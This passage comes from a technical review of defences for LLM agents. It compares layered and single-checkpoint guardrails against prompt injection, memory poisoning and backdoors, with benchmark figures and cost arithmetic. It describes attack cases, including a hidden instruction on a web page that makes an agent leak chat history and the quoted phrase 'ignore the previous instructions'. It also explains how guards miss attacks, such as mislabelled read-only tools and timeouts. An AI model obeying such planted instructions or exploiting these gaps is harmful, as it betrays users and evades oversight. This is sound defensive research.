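| The only check flags it | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Either of two checks flags it | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Both checks flag it | 81 | 10 | 89% |

The cheaper rule depends on how common attacks are. With the earlier figures of 4,000 euros per theft and 50 euros per lost task, requiring both checks to agree before stopping a run costs an average of 0.77 euros per run, while letting either check stop it costs 1.03 euros. If one run in 20 contains an attack, requiring agreement costs 38 euros per run and letting either check stop it costs 2.9 euros. The two rules cost the same when about one run in 730 contains an attack.

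The company can also match the remedy to the strength of the evidence. The software could ask the employee about a payment that only one check flags, and block a payment that both flag. This keeps most of the protection of the "either" rule and makes each false alarm less disruptive, as long as employees don't get so many questions that they approve everything.

### Why checks fail together

Checks often share a cause of error:

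- **The same model.** Two checks that use one language model with different instructions are likely to misunderstand the same text.
- **The same training data.** Guards trained on the same collection of known attacks will tend to miss the same unfamiliar ones.
- **The same misleading context.** A convincing but false note that a supplier has changed banks could mislead both a check on the invoice and a check on the payment.

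Errors can be correlated even when two checks share nothing, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose each check misses 5% of easy attacks and 35% of hard ones, and half of all attacks are hard. Each check misses 20% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, together they miss

(0.05² + 0.35²) / 2 = 6.25%

of attacks, compared with the 4% that the simple product predicts.

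Giving the checks different information makes their errors less correlated. If one check reads the invoice and the other compares the account number with the company's own records, a false note on the invoice affects only the first. Using different methods also helps, especially combining a fixed rule with a language model. A rule that allows payments only to known accounts will block a payment to a new account however persuasive the explanation, but it won't stop the wrong amount from going to a known account.

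A less accurate second check can therefore be the better choice. In the earlier example, the second check missed 20% of all attacks but 60% of those the first check missed. Replacing it with one that misses 40% of all attacks but only 30% of those the first check missed would cut the combined miss rate from 12% to 6%.

An attacker who adapts to the defences may defeat several checks at once, so miss rates measured on a fixed set of test attacks can be too low.

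### Testing independence on LlamaFirewall

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source agent guards that Meta also uses in its own products. Two address prompt injection. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier with 86 million parameters, scans incoming text for wording typical of attacks. AlignmentCheck, a large language model, checks the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has stopped pursuing the user's goal. A third, CodeShield, looks for security flaws in code the agent writes.

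Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an AI travel agent that opens a review page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an attacker. PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck both act as trajectory checks in this example. If PromptGuard flags the page, the software drops it. If PromptGuard misses the instruction and the agent starts summarising the chat history, AlignmentCheck can stop the run before any data is sent.

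The researchers tested the two guards separately and together on AgentDojo. The results below for each guard alone come from Learnopoly's *META AI OPEN-SOURCE LLAMAFIREWALL*, a summary of the release.

| Guards in place | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

Multiplying 7.5% by 2.9% would give a prediction that is far too low, because the agents resisted most attacks without help and both figures already include that resistance. The right comparison uses only the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. PromptGuard let through 7.5 / 17.6 = 43% of these, and AlignmentCheck let through 2.9 / 17.6 = 16%. If their errors were independent, the attack success rate with both would be

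(7.5% × 2.9%) / 17.6% ≈ 1.24%

The measured rate was 1.75%, about 40% higher than the 1.24% expected if the two checks missed attacks independently. AlignmentCheck let through 23% of the attacks that had got past PromptGuard, compared with 16% of all attacks. Complete overlap would have given 2.9%, so the correlation is moderate at most. It might even be chance, since the difference would be only about three attacks in a test of 600.

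The guards' errors are plausibly somewhat correlated, even though the guards use different evidence. One attack in Meta's documentation tells the travel agent to send the customer's passport scans and card details "to better complete the vacation-planning task". It contains no typical attack wording for PromptGuard to detect, and it makes the theft look like part of the job, which probably makes it harder for AlignmentCheck to detect too.

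Adding PromptGuard to AlignmentCheck cut the remaining attacks by 40%. PromptGuard adds little delay, taking 19.3 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *securing application to application traffic with ai agi ml powered virtual firewalls*. AlignmentCheck has greater drawbacks, as it needs a large model and lowered task success by 4.3%.

#### The same guards on other attacks

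LlamaFirewall did much worse in tests by other researchers. *MAS-Guard* compares several defences on six benchmarks, four of them with teams of agents. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, LlamaFirewall cut the average attack success rate only from 27.1% to 22.1%. It did well on Agent Security Bench, cutting the rate from 44.6% to 19.6%, but made no clear difference on OverThink, where retrieved documents contain decoy puzzles that make the model waste time reasoning.

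The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the researchers used a different model for AlignmentCheck and were testing a competitor to their own system. But both guards look mainly for hijacked agents, and a decoy puzzle is a different kind of attack, so a combined miss rate measured on AgentDojo shouldn't be used to predict protection against every attack.

#### A second test of independence

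MAS-Guard combines two kinds of model-based check. Local checks look for planted instructions and for actions the user didn't intend. Semantic checks compare messages between agents with the agents' written charters. The researchers ran each kind alone and then both together. The last column uses the same formula as for LlamaFirewall. The top row also includes OmniLeak, on which almost no attacks succeeded even without checks.

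| Benchmark | No checks | Local only | Semantic only | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 27.1% | 7.8% | 21.7% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| ACIArena (instructions that spread between agents) | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| AgentLeak (private data) | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 44.6% | 15.0% | 36.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| OverThink | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
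| TAMAS (attacks on teams of agents) | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Across all six benchmarks combined, the two kinds of check did better together than they would be expected to if they were independent. But they did not clearly beat that prediction on any single benchmark, and they did worse than predicted on AgentLeak and Agent Security Bench. Applying the formula to each benchmark and then averaging the results, weighted by number of cases, gives a prediction of 4.5%, slightly below the actual 5.1%.

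The difference arises because the two kinds of check catch different attacks. Local checks stopped every decoy puzzle but almost none of the instructions that spread between agents, while semantic checks stopped half of those instructions but none of the puzzles. In the earlier example, by contrast, both checks had trouble with the same attacks. When local and semantic checks could both detect an attack, their misses overlapped somewhat, perhaps partly because they used the same guard model, Gemma 4.

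MAS-Guard also has fixed rules about which agents may exchange messages, in what format and with what capabilities. On their own, these rules cut attack success only from 27.1% to 26.4%, because most attacks used permitted routes and formats. Adding a different kind of check improves protection only if the attacks break that check's rules.

### Limiting delay and cost

Running checks one after another adds their delays together. Running them in parallel takes only as long as the slowest check, but uses just as much computing. AgentDoG reduces both delay and computing by checking once, before the reply. The designs below check throughout the run but don't run every check every time.

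If a cheap check costs *c₁* per action and passes a share *e* of actions to an expensive one that costs *c₂*, the average cost per action is

*c₁* + *e* × *c₂*

When a first check decides which actions need a second, more resource-intensive check, the saving is largest if the first uses far fewer resources and sends few actions to the second. But if the first check wrongly approves an unsafe action, the second never runs on it.

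#### Choosing checks by event

MAS-Guard selects its local checks by event type. A user's message goes to one check for injected instructions, and a tool result goes to another. A proposed action goes to a check on whether the user intended it, unless the developer has marked the tool as read-only. When several checks apply to one event, they run in parallel, and the software follows the strictest verdict.

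The full system cut attack success from 27–31% to 4–9% with three agent models, and success on ordinary tasks fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. A language model wrote the charters separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's documentation and sample cases, so companies with less precise charters would probably get less protection.

The paper reports that its research cost about $80,000 in total, including development, but does not report how much the selection saves. The saving should depend mostly on how many of an agent's actions are read-only. An assistant that opens 50 invoices and makes five payments would need the check on proposed actions only five times.

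The exemption for read-only tools is safe only if the tools are labelled correctly. In Meta's travel example, the agent would leak the chat history through the kind of web request normally used to fetch data. A developer could easily mark that tool as read-only, and MAS-Guard would then not check whether the user intended the request.

Other gaps come from the settings. The tested version has no local check for tool registrations or final replies, and its local checks allow doubtful cases. If a system-level check exceeds its time limit (45 seconds in the tests), the event goes ahead. These choices avoid interruptions, but a slow or overloaded guard would let more attacks through.

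#### From fixed rules to a large model

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts every proposed action into a common format and checks it in up to four stages. The first applies fixed rules about tools, targets and dangerous operations. The second looks for sensitive values, including those the software recorded when an earlier tool returned them. If one agent looks up a phone number and another tries to email it, the software can recognise the number without either agent reporting where it came from. In the third stage, a small language model checks actions that the rules don't settle. In the fourth, a large one reviews those that remain doubtful or that a rule has marked for review.

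The first two stages made the right decision in 280 of 300 test cases written to fit the system's policies, with a typical delay of well under a millisecond. They missed all ten disguised sensitive values and blocked all ten harmless values that looked sensitive, such as order numbers. The language models corrected only one of these 20 errors, and a rule added later corrected another. When an early stage can make a final decision, later stages can't correct its mistakes.

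However, the fixed rules aren't enough without the models. In another 100 cases, half the actions wrote sensitive data that was new to the software. The first two stages caught none of these 50, but with the language models added, the checks caught all of them.

A harder test used 1,220 recorded actions from AgentDojo runs. It compared the staged system with running Qwen3.8-27B, the large model from the system's last stage, directly on every action.

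| | Large model on every action | OpenAgentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to the large model | 1,220 | 502 |
| Unsafe actions missed, out of 352 | 5 | 12 |
| Safe actions flagged, out of 868 | 99 | 17 |

The staged system made 59% fewer calls to the large model, but the total saving is smaller because the small model still has to assess most actions. If every action needs a call to the small model, and that call costs a tenth as much as a call to the large model, the total cost is 0.1 + 0.41 = 51% of the cost of using the large model throughout.

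False alarms fell because the staged system routed only 156 safe actions to the large model, instead of all 868. The model flagged 11% of those 156, about the same share as when it reviewed everything.

However, the staged system missed seven more attacks, for a total of 12. Five of these misses happened before the large model could review the action, and the large model itself missed the other seven. With the costs from the invoice example, the staged system would be cheaper as long as fewer than about 6% of actions were unsafe. In the test, 29% were unsafe, but most companies' agents should face attacks far less often.

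#### Checking only when the agent senses a risk

Spider-Sense, a system by Yu and colleagues, lets the agent decide when to run a check. The agent is instructed to watch for danger in the request, its plan, its actions and its tool results. When something seems suspicious, the agent wraps it in a special template, which pauses the run and starts a check.

The check first compares the suspicious text with a database of known attacks. It converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close that list is to the one for each stored attack. If the closest match scores above a threshold, the check returns that match immediately. Otherwise, a language model examines the text alongside the most similar attacks. The agent receives the result and makes the final decision.

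In one example, a user asks an agent to upload the daily system logs to cloud storage. The agent detects a possible risk and starts a check. No known attack is similar enough to the action, so a language model examines it and flags a possible data leak. The agent then asks the user for details of the storage location before uploading anything.

The table shows the average time per task in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. GuardAgent and AGrail are earlier systems that check the agent at fixed points.

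| Agent model | No added defence | Spider-Sense | GuardAgent | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 21.6 s | 23.4 s (+8%) | 75.9 s (+251%) | 103.9 s (+381%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5 s | 41.7 s (+37%) | 90.6 s (+197%) | 121.4 s (+298%) |

The paper's headline figure of 8.3% is therefore the better of two results, though even the other, 37%, is much less than the other systems added. Spider-Sense also let fewer attacks through than those systems. It cut attack success from 45.5% to 13.6% with Qwen-max and from 35.2% to 9.5% with Claude, and it had the lowest false alarm rate with both models.

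Removing the check's database step left the system about as safe but much slower, while removing its language model step made the system faster but caused it to miss more complex attacks.

The main weakness is that a risk the agent doesn't sense never reaches either step. Turning off sensing for actions alone raised attack success by 29.9 percentage points. The agent's errors and the defence's errors are also likely to be correlated, because a planted instruction that misleads the agent may also keep it from sensing the risk. Even after a correct warning, the same agent chooses what to do next.

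For the invoice assistant, the company could combine this approach with a fixed rule. The software would check every payment, whether or not the assistant requested it, and the assistant could request extra checks on anything suspicious it reads. If the assistant makes only a few payments per run, the compulsory checks would add little delay. If a planted line tricked the assistant into making a payment, the software would still check that payment.

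## Several stages or one checkpoint: the argument and the tests

A company that already checks every payment before it goes out could stop there. A further check, on the request, the invoices or the summary, is worth adding only if it prevents harm or saves tasks that the payment check would not. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes the usual position in computer security, that "no single-layer defense is sufficient" and several independent controls should cover for one another's failures. The argument for checks at several stages has four premises:

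1. Risks arise at different points in a run.
2. A check at each point has evidence that checks elsewhere lack.
3. Catching a risk where it arises leaves better remedies.
4. The added errors, delay and cost are tolerable.

### Different sources, the same harm

The invoice assistant could go wrong because of a harmful request, a false supplier note, a planted line or its own mistake. These risks enter the run at different points, but each leads to theft only through a payment. One good check on payments could stop them all without identifying the source.

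This objection applies only to harms that pass through a common point. A salary copied into the summary never reaches the payment check, and Toyoda and colleagues point out that code an agent runs can open a network connection without a tool call. A company should therefore count the ways that harm can leave the system, which may be fewer than the ways that risk can enter it.

### Evidence that other stages lack

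If the software keeps a full log, a check on the payment can use the request, the supplier notes and the invoice text. Earlier checks get evidence sooner, but none that the payment check lacks. In practice, however, many checks receive only part of the log, and a guard may miss one planted line in a long record. A separate check on the invoice alone might catch that line.

An extra stage can also add nothing. *MutMem* (2026) tested a series of defences against poisoned memories. Without them, the system selected a poisoned memory for 94 of 100 targets. With a signed label on each stored memory, it selected none. Adding a detector changed nothing in 200 comparisons, and no poisoned memories reached the last defence, which was meant to withhold them. The later defences might help against other attacks, but this test provides no evidence of that.

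A stage's contribution is also easy to misjudge. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied a gateway that screens text for prompt injection and sends borderline cases to a small classifier. When they switched the classifier off and ran 25,000 prompts, between 12 and 674 decisions changed, depending on what the system did with the borderline cases instead. They then left the classifier in place but fixed its answer in advance. Its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions, all on attacks that a "harmless" verdict would let through, so the classifier could only make those decisions worse. A much stronger classifier in the same position barely changed the results.

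Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also examined 19 layered defences. Sixteen were tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their value, and none came with a report of the mix of attacks and harmless inputs that reached the later stages. This is a reason for some caution about claims that every layer of a system contributes.

### The stage or the remedy

Detecting the planted line before the assistant reads it allows a better remedy than detecting the theft in the summary. But much of the benefit can come from what the software does after detection, and a single check can trigger the same recovery.

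When *AgentVisor* (2026) only blocked attacks, the agent completed the user's task in 0% of direct-injection cases and 13.3% of indirect-injection cases. Adding a correction step, which removes the injected task and continues with the rest, raised these figures to 85.6% and 66.7%. Removing recovery from *SecureGARD* (2026) lowered its two measures of task completion by 8.3 and 9.8 points and left attack success unchanged. Task completion changed in both experiments even though neither moved the checks to a different stage, so a fair comparison of single-stage and multi-stage designs has to give both the same recovery.

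### Defences that get in each other's way

Extra checks can do more damage than you would predict from their separate false alarm rates, because one defence can spoil the input of the next. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences against prompt injection in 65 sets of one to four. Some defences change the model's input, some restrict or check tool calls, and others clean tool results. Every set ran on the same AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 40 times without an attack and 240 times with one.

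| Defences | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success | Text processed, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 1.0× |
| Markers around outside text, limit on tools | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 0.6× |
| Check on actions, cleaning of tool results | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 3.0× |
| Markers, check on actions, two kinds of cleaning | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | About 3× |

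Together, the four defences stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defences. For example, cleaning could remove evidence that a later check needed to approve an action, and added markers could corrupt a file's identifier. Fixing these interactions raised completion from 5% to 35%, still less than half the rate with no defence.

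The set of four defences also did no better than the pair with markers and a limit on tools when attackers tailored their attacks to the exact defences in place. In both cases, 8% of the attacks succeeded.

Careful design can avoid much of this damage. Chen and colleagues turned their repairs into a set of rules, which a coding agent then used to select and repair six new combinations. With these repairs, the completion rate for ordinary tasks was 100%, compared with 85.4% for repairs made without the rules, and no attack succeeded. The errors can therefore be tolerable, but only a test of the whole combination can show that.

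A combination of checks that works with one agent may also fail with another. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests attacks on agents that operate a simulated control room. Whether adding guardrail layers reduced attack success depended on the model behind the agents. The paper suggests this is because the layers react to recognisable structures, such as a formal request for an action, while Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote harmful messages as ordinary prose.

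### Three simpler designs

#### One late checkpoint

*AgentDoG 1.5* argues for a single check just before the reply, because it can examine the whole run and makes only one decision, which leaves only one chance of a false alarm. This design suits an agent that only reads and answers. If the agent also takes actions, the company would have to hold every consequential one until the check had finished.

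Seeing the end of a run can also mislead a checker. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for errors in 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions. Giving the models the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, from 64% to 80%. But the gain was concentrated on solutions with wrong answers. There was no evidence of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step.

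Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of flawed solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. The test used physics solutions, not agent runs, but it suggests a similar weakness in late checks. If the invoice assistant's summary reports that every invoice has been paid, a late check may be more likely to miss problems in how the assistant paid them.

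In one condition of the same study, the models judged one step at a time, without seeing the later steps. Any flagged step counted against the whole solution, so longer solutions had more chances of a false alarm. A late checkpoint avoids that problem but delays any response.

#### One check before every action

A check before each action can prevent any harm that needs a tool call, and it has more evidence than a check on the request. *GuardianAgentBench* puts its rule-based guardrails at this point to catch the most common failures in its tests.

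*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For the invoice assistant, the trigger could be a payment, the condition an amount above 1,000 euros, and the response a request for the employee's confirmation. A developer can also have the agent re-examine its own decision. The rules are predictable, but someone has to anticipate the danger and write a rule for it.

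A language model can do the same job without a list of dangers. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) normally starts with two layers that need less computation and sends only 3.1% of decisions to a model that acts as judge. On its own, the judge allowed an average of 98.0% of legitimate work and blocked 95.4% of attacks across seven agents. The researchers had tuned its instructions and caution that the setting was favourable. Still, a single check could provide most of the protection here, and a major benefit of the other layers was fewer calls to the judge.

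The best place for a single check can depend on the agent. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared a check on the agent's text with a check on its proposed tool calls. Both could stop a tool call and ran on the same 400 scenarios with four models.

| Check | Unsafe actions, average of four models | Unsafe actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Agent's text | 8.1% | 2.4% |
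| Proposed tool call | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Proposed tool call, with a chance to revise the plan | 7.1% | 6.0% |

On average, the difference between checking the text and checking the tool call could easily be chance. The text check did much better with Claude, while the tool-call check did better with the other three models. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in words, it usually doesn't call the tool either, so its text is a good indicator of its actions. Task completion stayed at 70–71% in every condition. Verma and colleagues work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, but the weak result for their own method makes bias less of a concern here.

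Checks on actions still miss harm when the action doesn't look bad. In the tests of PIPES, a false restaurant rating led to an order that appeared to be exactly what the user wanted.

#### Limits on permissions

A company can also reduce what any check has to detect, for example by letting the agent pay only accounts already on file. Computer scientists call this the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task.

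Toyoda and colleagues describe two systems that apply this idea to agents. Progent uses rules on tool names and arguments, which it can only narrow during a run. CaMeL derives permissions from the user's request and controls which data can flow where, so text in an invoice can't add permissions.

The best pair of defences in the *DefenseComposer* table includes a limit of this kind. One defence marks the boundaries of outside text, and the other restricts the tools available to the agent. Together they cut attack success from 13.3% to 0.4%, and the agent completed only one fewer of the 40 ordinary tasks. The agent also processed 40% less text, which saved money.

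Limits can't stop misuse of a permission that the agent needs. The assistant could still pay a genuine supplier ten times too much. Toyoda and colleagues mention several attacks in which an agent causes harm while staying within its authority. They also found only one published test of a policy-based monitor against attackers who adapt to it. The monitor, Progent, passed, but the test used a single attack template. Limits therefore don't replace checks, though they may leave so little to detect that one check is enough.

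### Early tests and SafeHarness

An early study, *Safeguarding AI Agents* (Domkundwar, NS and colleagues, 2024), compared a filter on the input and output, a safety agent that edits the answer, and a check between every step. With GPT-4o, the three designs scored 2.94, 2.81 and 3.00 out of 3 for safe responses to malicious text prompts, against 1.87 with no protection. The whole data set had only 21 prompts, too few to rank the three designs. The prompts were also openly harmful, and a check at the start can usually recognise such prompts.

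Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarness*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that an agent needs four layers of defence, one for each phase of its work, and that four are enough:

- **Inform** screens the request, memories and tool results. It strips out hidden characters, searches for known attack phrases and has a language model clean anything suspicious. It also labels each piece of text with its source and how far to trust it.
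- **Verify** checks proposed tool calls. Rules give each call a risk score, and a language model judges the middling ones. If the model is unsure, it considers whether the user's request or planted text caused the call.
- **Constrain** sorts tools into five levels of risk, from read-only to destructive. Each permission has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.
- **Correct** saves the state of the run, restores it after a confirmed attack and temporarily removes access to the riskiest tools.

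The layers also exchange information, so a series of small warnings can make the whole system stricter, which four separate checks wouldn't do. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions break a rule, a language model has to review every later action. The system restores lost permissions step by step after a period of safe behaviour.

The argument that four layers are sufficient has a gap, because the published procedure sends the agent's final answer to the user without checking it. The claim that all four are necessary is based on reasoning about their roles, since Lin and colleagues compare SafeHarness with other systems but don't report tests that remove one layer at a time.

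They tested it on 200 tasks, both without an attack and with five kinds of attack. The table averages their results over three agent designs and two modes of a DeepSeek model. A correct refusal can count as safe completion, because many of the tasks cannot be carried out safely.

| Protection | Attack success | Attacked tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 41% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 41% | 53% |
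| Filter on input and output | 48% | 46% |
| Copy of LlamaFirewall's design | 47% | 46% |
| SafeHarness | 30% | 60% |

SafeHarness let through the fewest attacks, but safety instructions with no added check did better than either of the other two systems. In the design where a second agent reviews each action, the instructions led to slightly more safe completions than SafeHarness did, with both modes of the model.

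The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more stages, because SafeHarness was also far stricter. In one setting, it intercepted 1,152 actions, while the input and output filter intercepted 88. GPT-4o-mini both judged actions inside SafeHarness and scored the results, so the same mistakes may have affected both the check and the scores.

### S³

S³, by Xiao and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether checks at several stages do better than one. It introduces a benchmark of 675 cases in a simulated home, where an agent has 15 tools for actions such as pouring a drink or turning on an appliance. A typical case combines a harmless job with a dangerous one, such as putting a book on a table and then heating a credit card in a microwave. To complete the task safely, the agent has to do the harmless job and leave out the dangerous one.

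The benchmark introduces the danger in six ways, and the researchers chose an existing check for each.

| Risk | How the danger enters | Matching check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user's message contains a dangerous instruction | LC-GuardRail |
| Memory poisoning | A stored memory contains a dangerous request and plan | A-MemGuard |
| Backdoor | A trigger word activates a hidden instruction and produces a dangerous plan | AgentSpec*, a version for plans |
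| Selection perturbation | The test replaces the agent's chosen tool call with a dangerous one | AgentSpec |
| Environment perturbation | The test makes the room unsafe during an action | AIR |
| Observation injection | A tool result contains a dangerous instruction | ParseData |

Three of these are attacks on the agent's inputs that could also affect an office assistant: the injection in a message, the injection in a tool result, and the poisoned memory. The two perturbations imitate accidents. In one, the plan is sound but the agent picks the wrong tool call. In the other, the plan and the call are both sound, but something goes wrong during execution.

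S³ runs all six checks through a separate guard agent. Simple rules first remove checks that a step doesn't need, and the guard chooses from the rest. When the guard detects a danger, a recovery module either removes the cause so that the task can continue or repairs the damage. A language model converted each check from its original form into instructions for the guard. In separate tests, the converted checks disagreed with the originals in less than 6% of cases.

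#### Attack success

The table shows how often the dangerous behaviour succeeded. Harm that the system repaired afterwards doesn't count as a success.

| Protection | Direct injection | Memory | Backdoor | Selection | Environment | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57.8% | 95.6% | 54.8% |
| LC-GuardRail | 39.3% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% | 95.6% | 56.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 100% | 0% | 98.5% | 55.6% | 88.9% | 51.1% |
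| AgentSpec* | 8.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 51.1% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| AgentSpec | 2.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 1.5% |
| AIR | 1.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0% | 2.2% |
| ParseData | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% | 95.6% | 0% |
| LlamaFirewall | 58.5% | 60.0% | 14.8% | 62.2% | 95.6% | 25.9% |
| SafeHarness | 6.7% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 91.1% | 3.7% |
| S³ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some checks worked only at the stage where the researchers had placed them. LC-GuardRail, the input filter, cut the success rate of direct injection from 100% to 39.3% but did nothing against poisoned memories. ParseData stopped every injection in a tool result but almost no other attacks.

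AgentSpec is the main counterexample. It checks only the agent's choice of tool, yet it held attack success to 2.2% or less for five of the six risks. This supports the objection that attacks from different sources cause harm at a common point. A dangerous instruction can come from a message, a memory or a tool result, but the agent still has to choose a tool call to carry it out.

For environment perturbation, every check except AIR left attack success above 88%. This is partly because the test directly changes the room after the agent has chosen a safe action, which no check on the agent's decisions could prevent. AIR held attack success to 2.2% or less for all six risks because it repairs damage, such as a spill, after the action. In an office, that result would depend on whether the company could undo the action.

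#### Safe completion

S³ has a clearer advantage in how often the agent also finished the harmless job. The last column is the simple average of the six risks.

| Protection | Direct injection | Memory | Backdoor | Selection | Environment | Observation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.2% | 0% | 45.2% | 15% |
| AgentSpec | 88.1% | 89.6% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 76% |
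| AIR | 68.9% | 76.3% | 96.3% | 4.4% | 100% | 74.8% | 70% |
| LlamaFirewall | 0.7% | 6.7% | 81.5% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 24% |
| SafeHarness | 31.1% | 36.3% | 3.0% | 11.1% | 0% | 74.8% | 26% |
| S³ without recovery | 0% | 0% | 14.8% | 0% | 0% | 8.9% | 4% |
| S³ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

When tool results contained injections, AgentSpec prevented almost as much harm as S³, but its rate of safely completed tasks was 21 percentage points lower. Xiao and colleagues explain that an instruction such as "ignore the previous instructions" can make the agent abandon its original, harmless task. AgentSpec can block the dangerous call that follows, but by then the agent may already have stopped working on that task. A check on the tool result can remove the instruction before the agent reads it. This is good evidence that catching a risk where it arises allows a better remedy.

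It is less clear how many stages the agent needs. If a combination of AgentSpec and AIR matched AIR on environment perturbation and AgentSpec on everything else, its average safe completion would be about 92%. Adding ParseData for tool results would raise that to about 96%, close to the full system's 99.6%. Xiao and colleagues didn't test these combinations, and *DefenseComposer* shows why nobody should assume the parts would work together this well. But the estimate suggests that a few well-chosen checks could provide most of the benefit.

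#### Layers without recovery

LlamaFirewall and SafeHarness both check more than one stage, and both did worse than AgentSpec alone on average safe completion. LlamaFirewall's result is partly due to a mismatch with the test, because one of its main checks looks for departures from the user's goal, and some of the test's dangerous instructions come from the user. With the selection perturbation, LlamaFirewall raised an alarm every time, but the dangerous action still succeeded in 62% of cases and the agent never finished the harmless job.

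SafeHarness prevented most of the harm outside environment perturbation, so its low task completion has a different cause. According to Xiao and colleagues, it often notifies the agent that an action was blocked but gives no guidance on how to continue. Its rollback probably didn't help with the accidents because it starts only after SafeHarness has confirmed an attack.

S³ had the same problem when Xiao and colleagues removed its recovery module. It still detected every risk, but average safe completion fell from 99.6% to 4%, lower than with no protection. In the environment perturbation cases, it detected every risk but prevented none of the harm. Checks at six stages were therefore almost useless for completing tasks when the software could only block.

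#### Guard calls

S³ called its guard 10 to 16 times per task on average, depending on the risk. Without the rules that remove unneeded checks, it called the guard 25 to 37 times. Blocking without recovery needed only 1 to 9 calls, partly because most tasks ended early.

After a recovery, S³ also gives the agent guidance meant to keep it from repeating the mistake. Without this guidance, guard calls in the backdoor test rose from 12 to 41 per task, because the agent kept returning to the dangerous plan.

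Xiao and colleagues don't report how many guard calls the single checks or the rival frameworks made, or how long any system took to run. S³ may have done better partly because it used more computation for checking. A company with the same budget could instead give AgentSpec a stronger model to review doubtful calls.

#### How far the results apply

The same researchers designed S³ and the benchmark, and they gave the benchmark one risk for each stage that S³ protects, so a system that checks every stage is likely to do well on it. The averages also treat the six risks as equally common, though real risks are not. At the rates measured in the test, if nine in ten attacks came through tool results and the rest through the user's message, ParseData alone would give 90% safe completion and AgentSpec alone 80%.

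Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the good results of AgentSpec and AIR depend on high-quality rules written for the dangers in the benchmark. For example, a rule against metal in the microwave is easy to write when the test includes a credit card in the microwave. New dangers would probably get past AgentSpec and AIR more often, and past S³ too, since it uses the same rules. AgentSpec and AIR also share authors with S³, and those authors would know how to get the best results from them.

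The percentages are less precise than they look because they appear to come from only 45 cases for each of the two perturbations and 135 for each of the other risks. Zero successful attacks in 45 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. A second guard model from the same DeepSeek family gave almost the same results, with safe completion between 97.8% and 100%. This makes it less likely that the results were due to chance, but it doesn't show whether they hold for other kinds of tasks.

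The benchmark also leaves out the agent's answer, so it can't show whether a draft or final check would add anything. Because the full-system tests always include a danger, they don't show how often S³ would interrupt an ordinary run. When the researchers tested the six converted checks separately on harmless examples, none raised a false alarm. But the simulated home offers a narrow range of harmless actions, and real office work would contain more borderline cases.

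### No test at equal cost

As of late 2026, no published study appears to compare ingress, trajectory, draft and final checks on the same tasks with the same amount of checking. Chen and colleagues come closest. They tested many combinations of checks on the same tasks and measured the cost, but the cost varied about fivefold between combinations, and none included a check on the final answer. DeepResearchGuard checks both requests and reports, but it added the guards in one fixed order, and each one increased the cost.

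A fair test could give every design the same number of guard calls per run, such as 12, which is typical of S³. One design would spread the calls over several stages. Another would use them all to check proposed actions, perhaps by having several models vote on each doubtful one, and a third would use them all for a thorough review before the answer. All the designs would need the same permissions and the same recovery after a detection.

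The test would also need ordinary runs, attacks in realistic proportions and some actions that nobody can undo. The bank transfer in the invoice case would test timing better than a spilled glass of water, because the agent could clean up the water after a late check and still get full marks.
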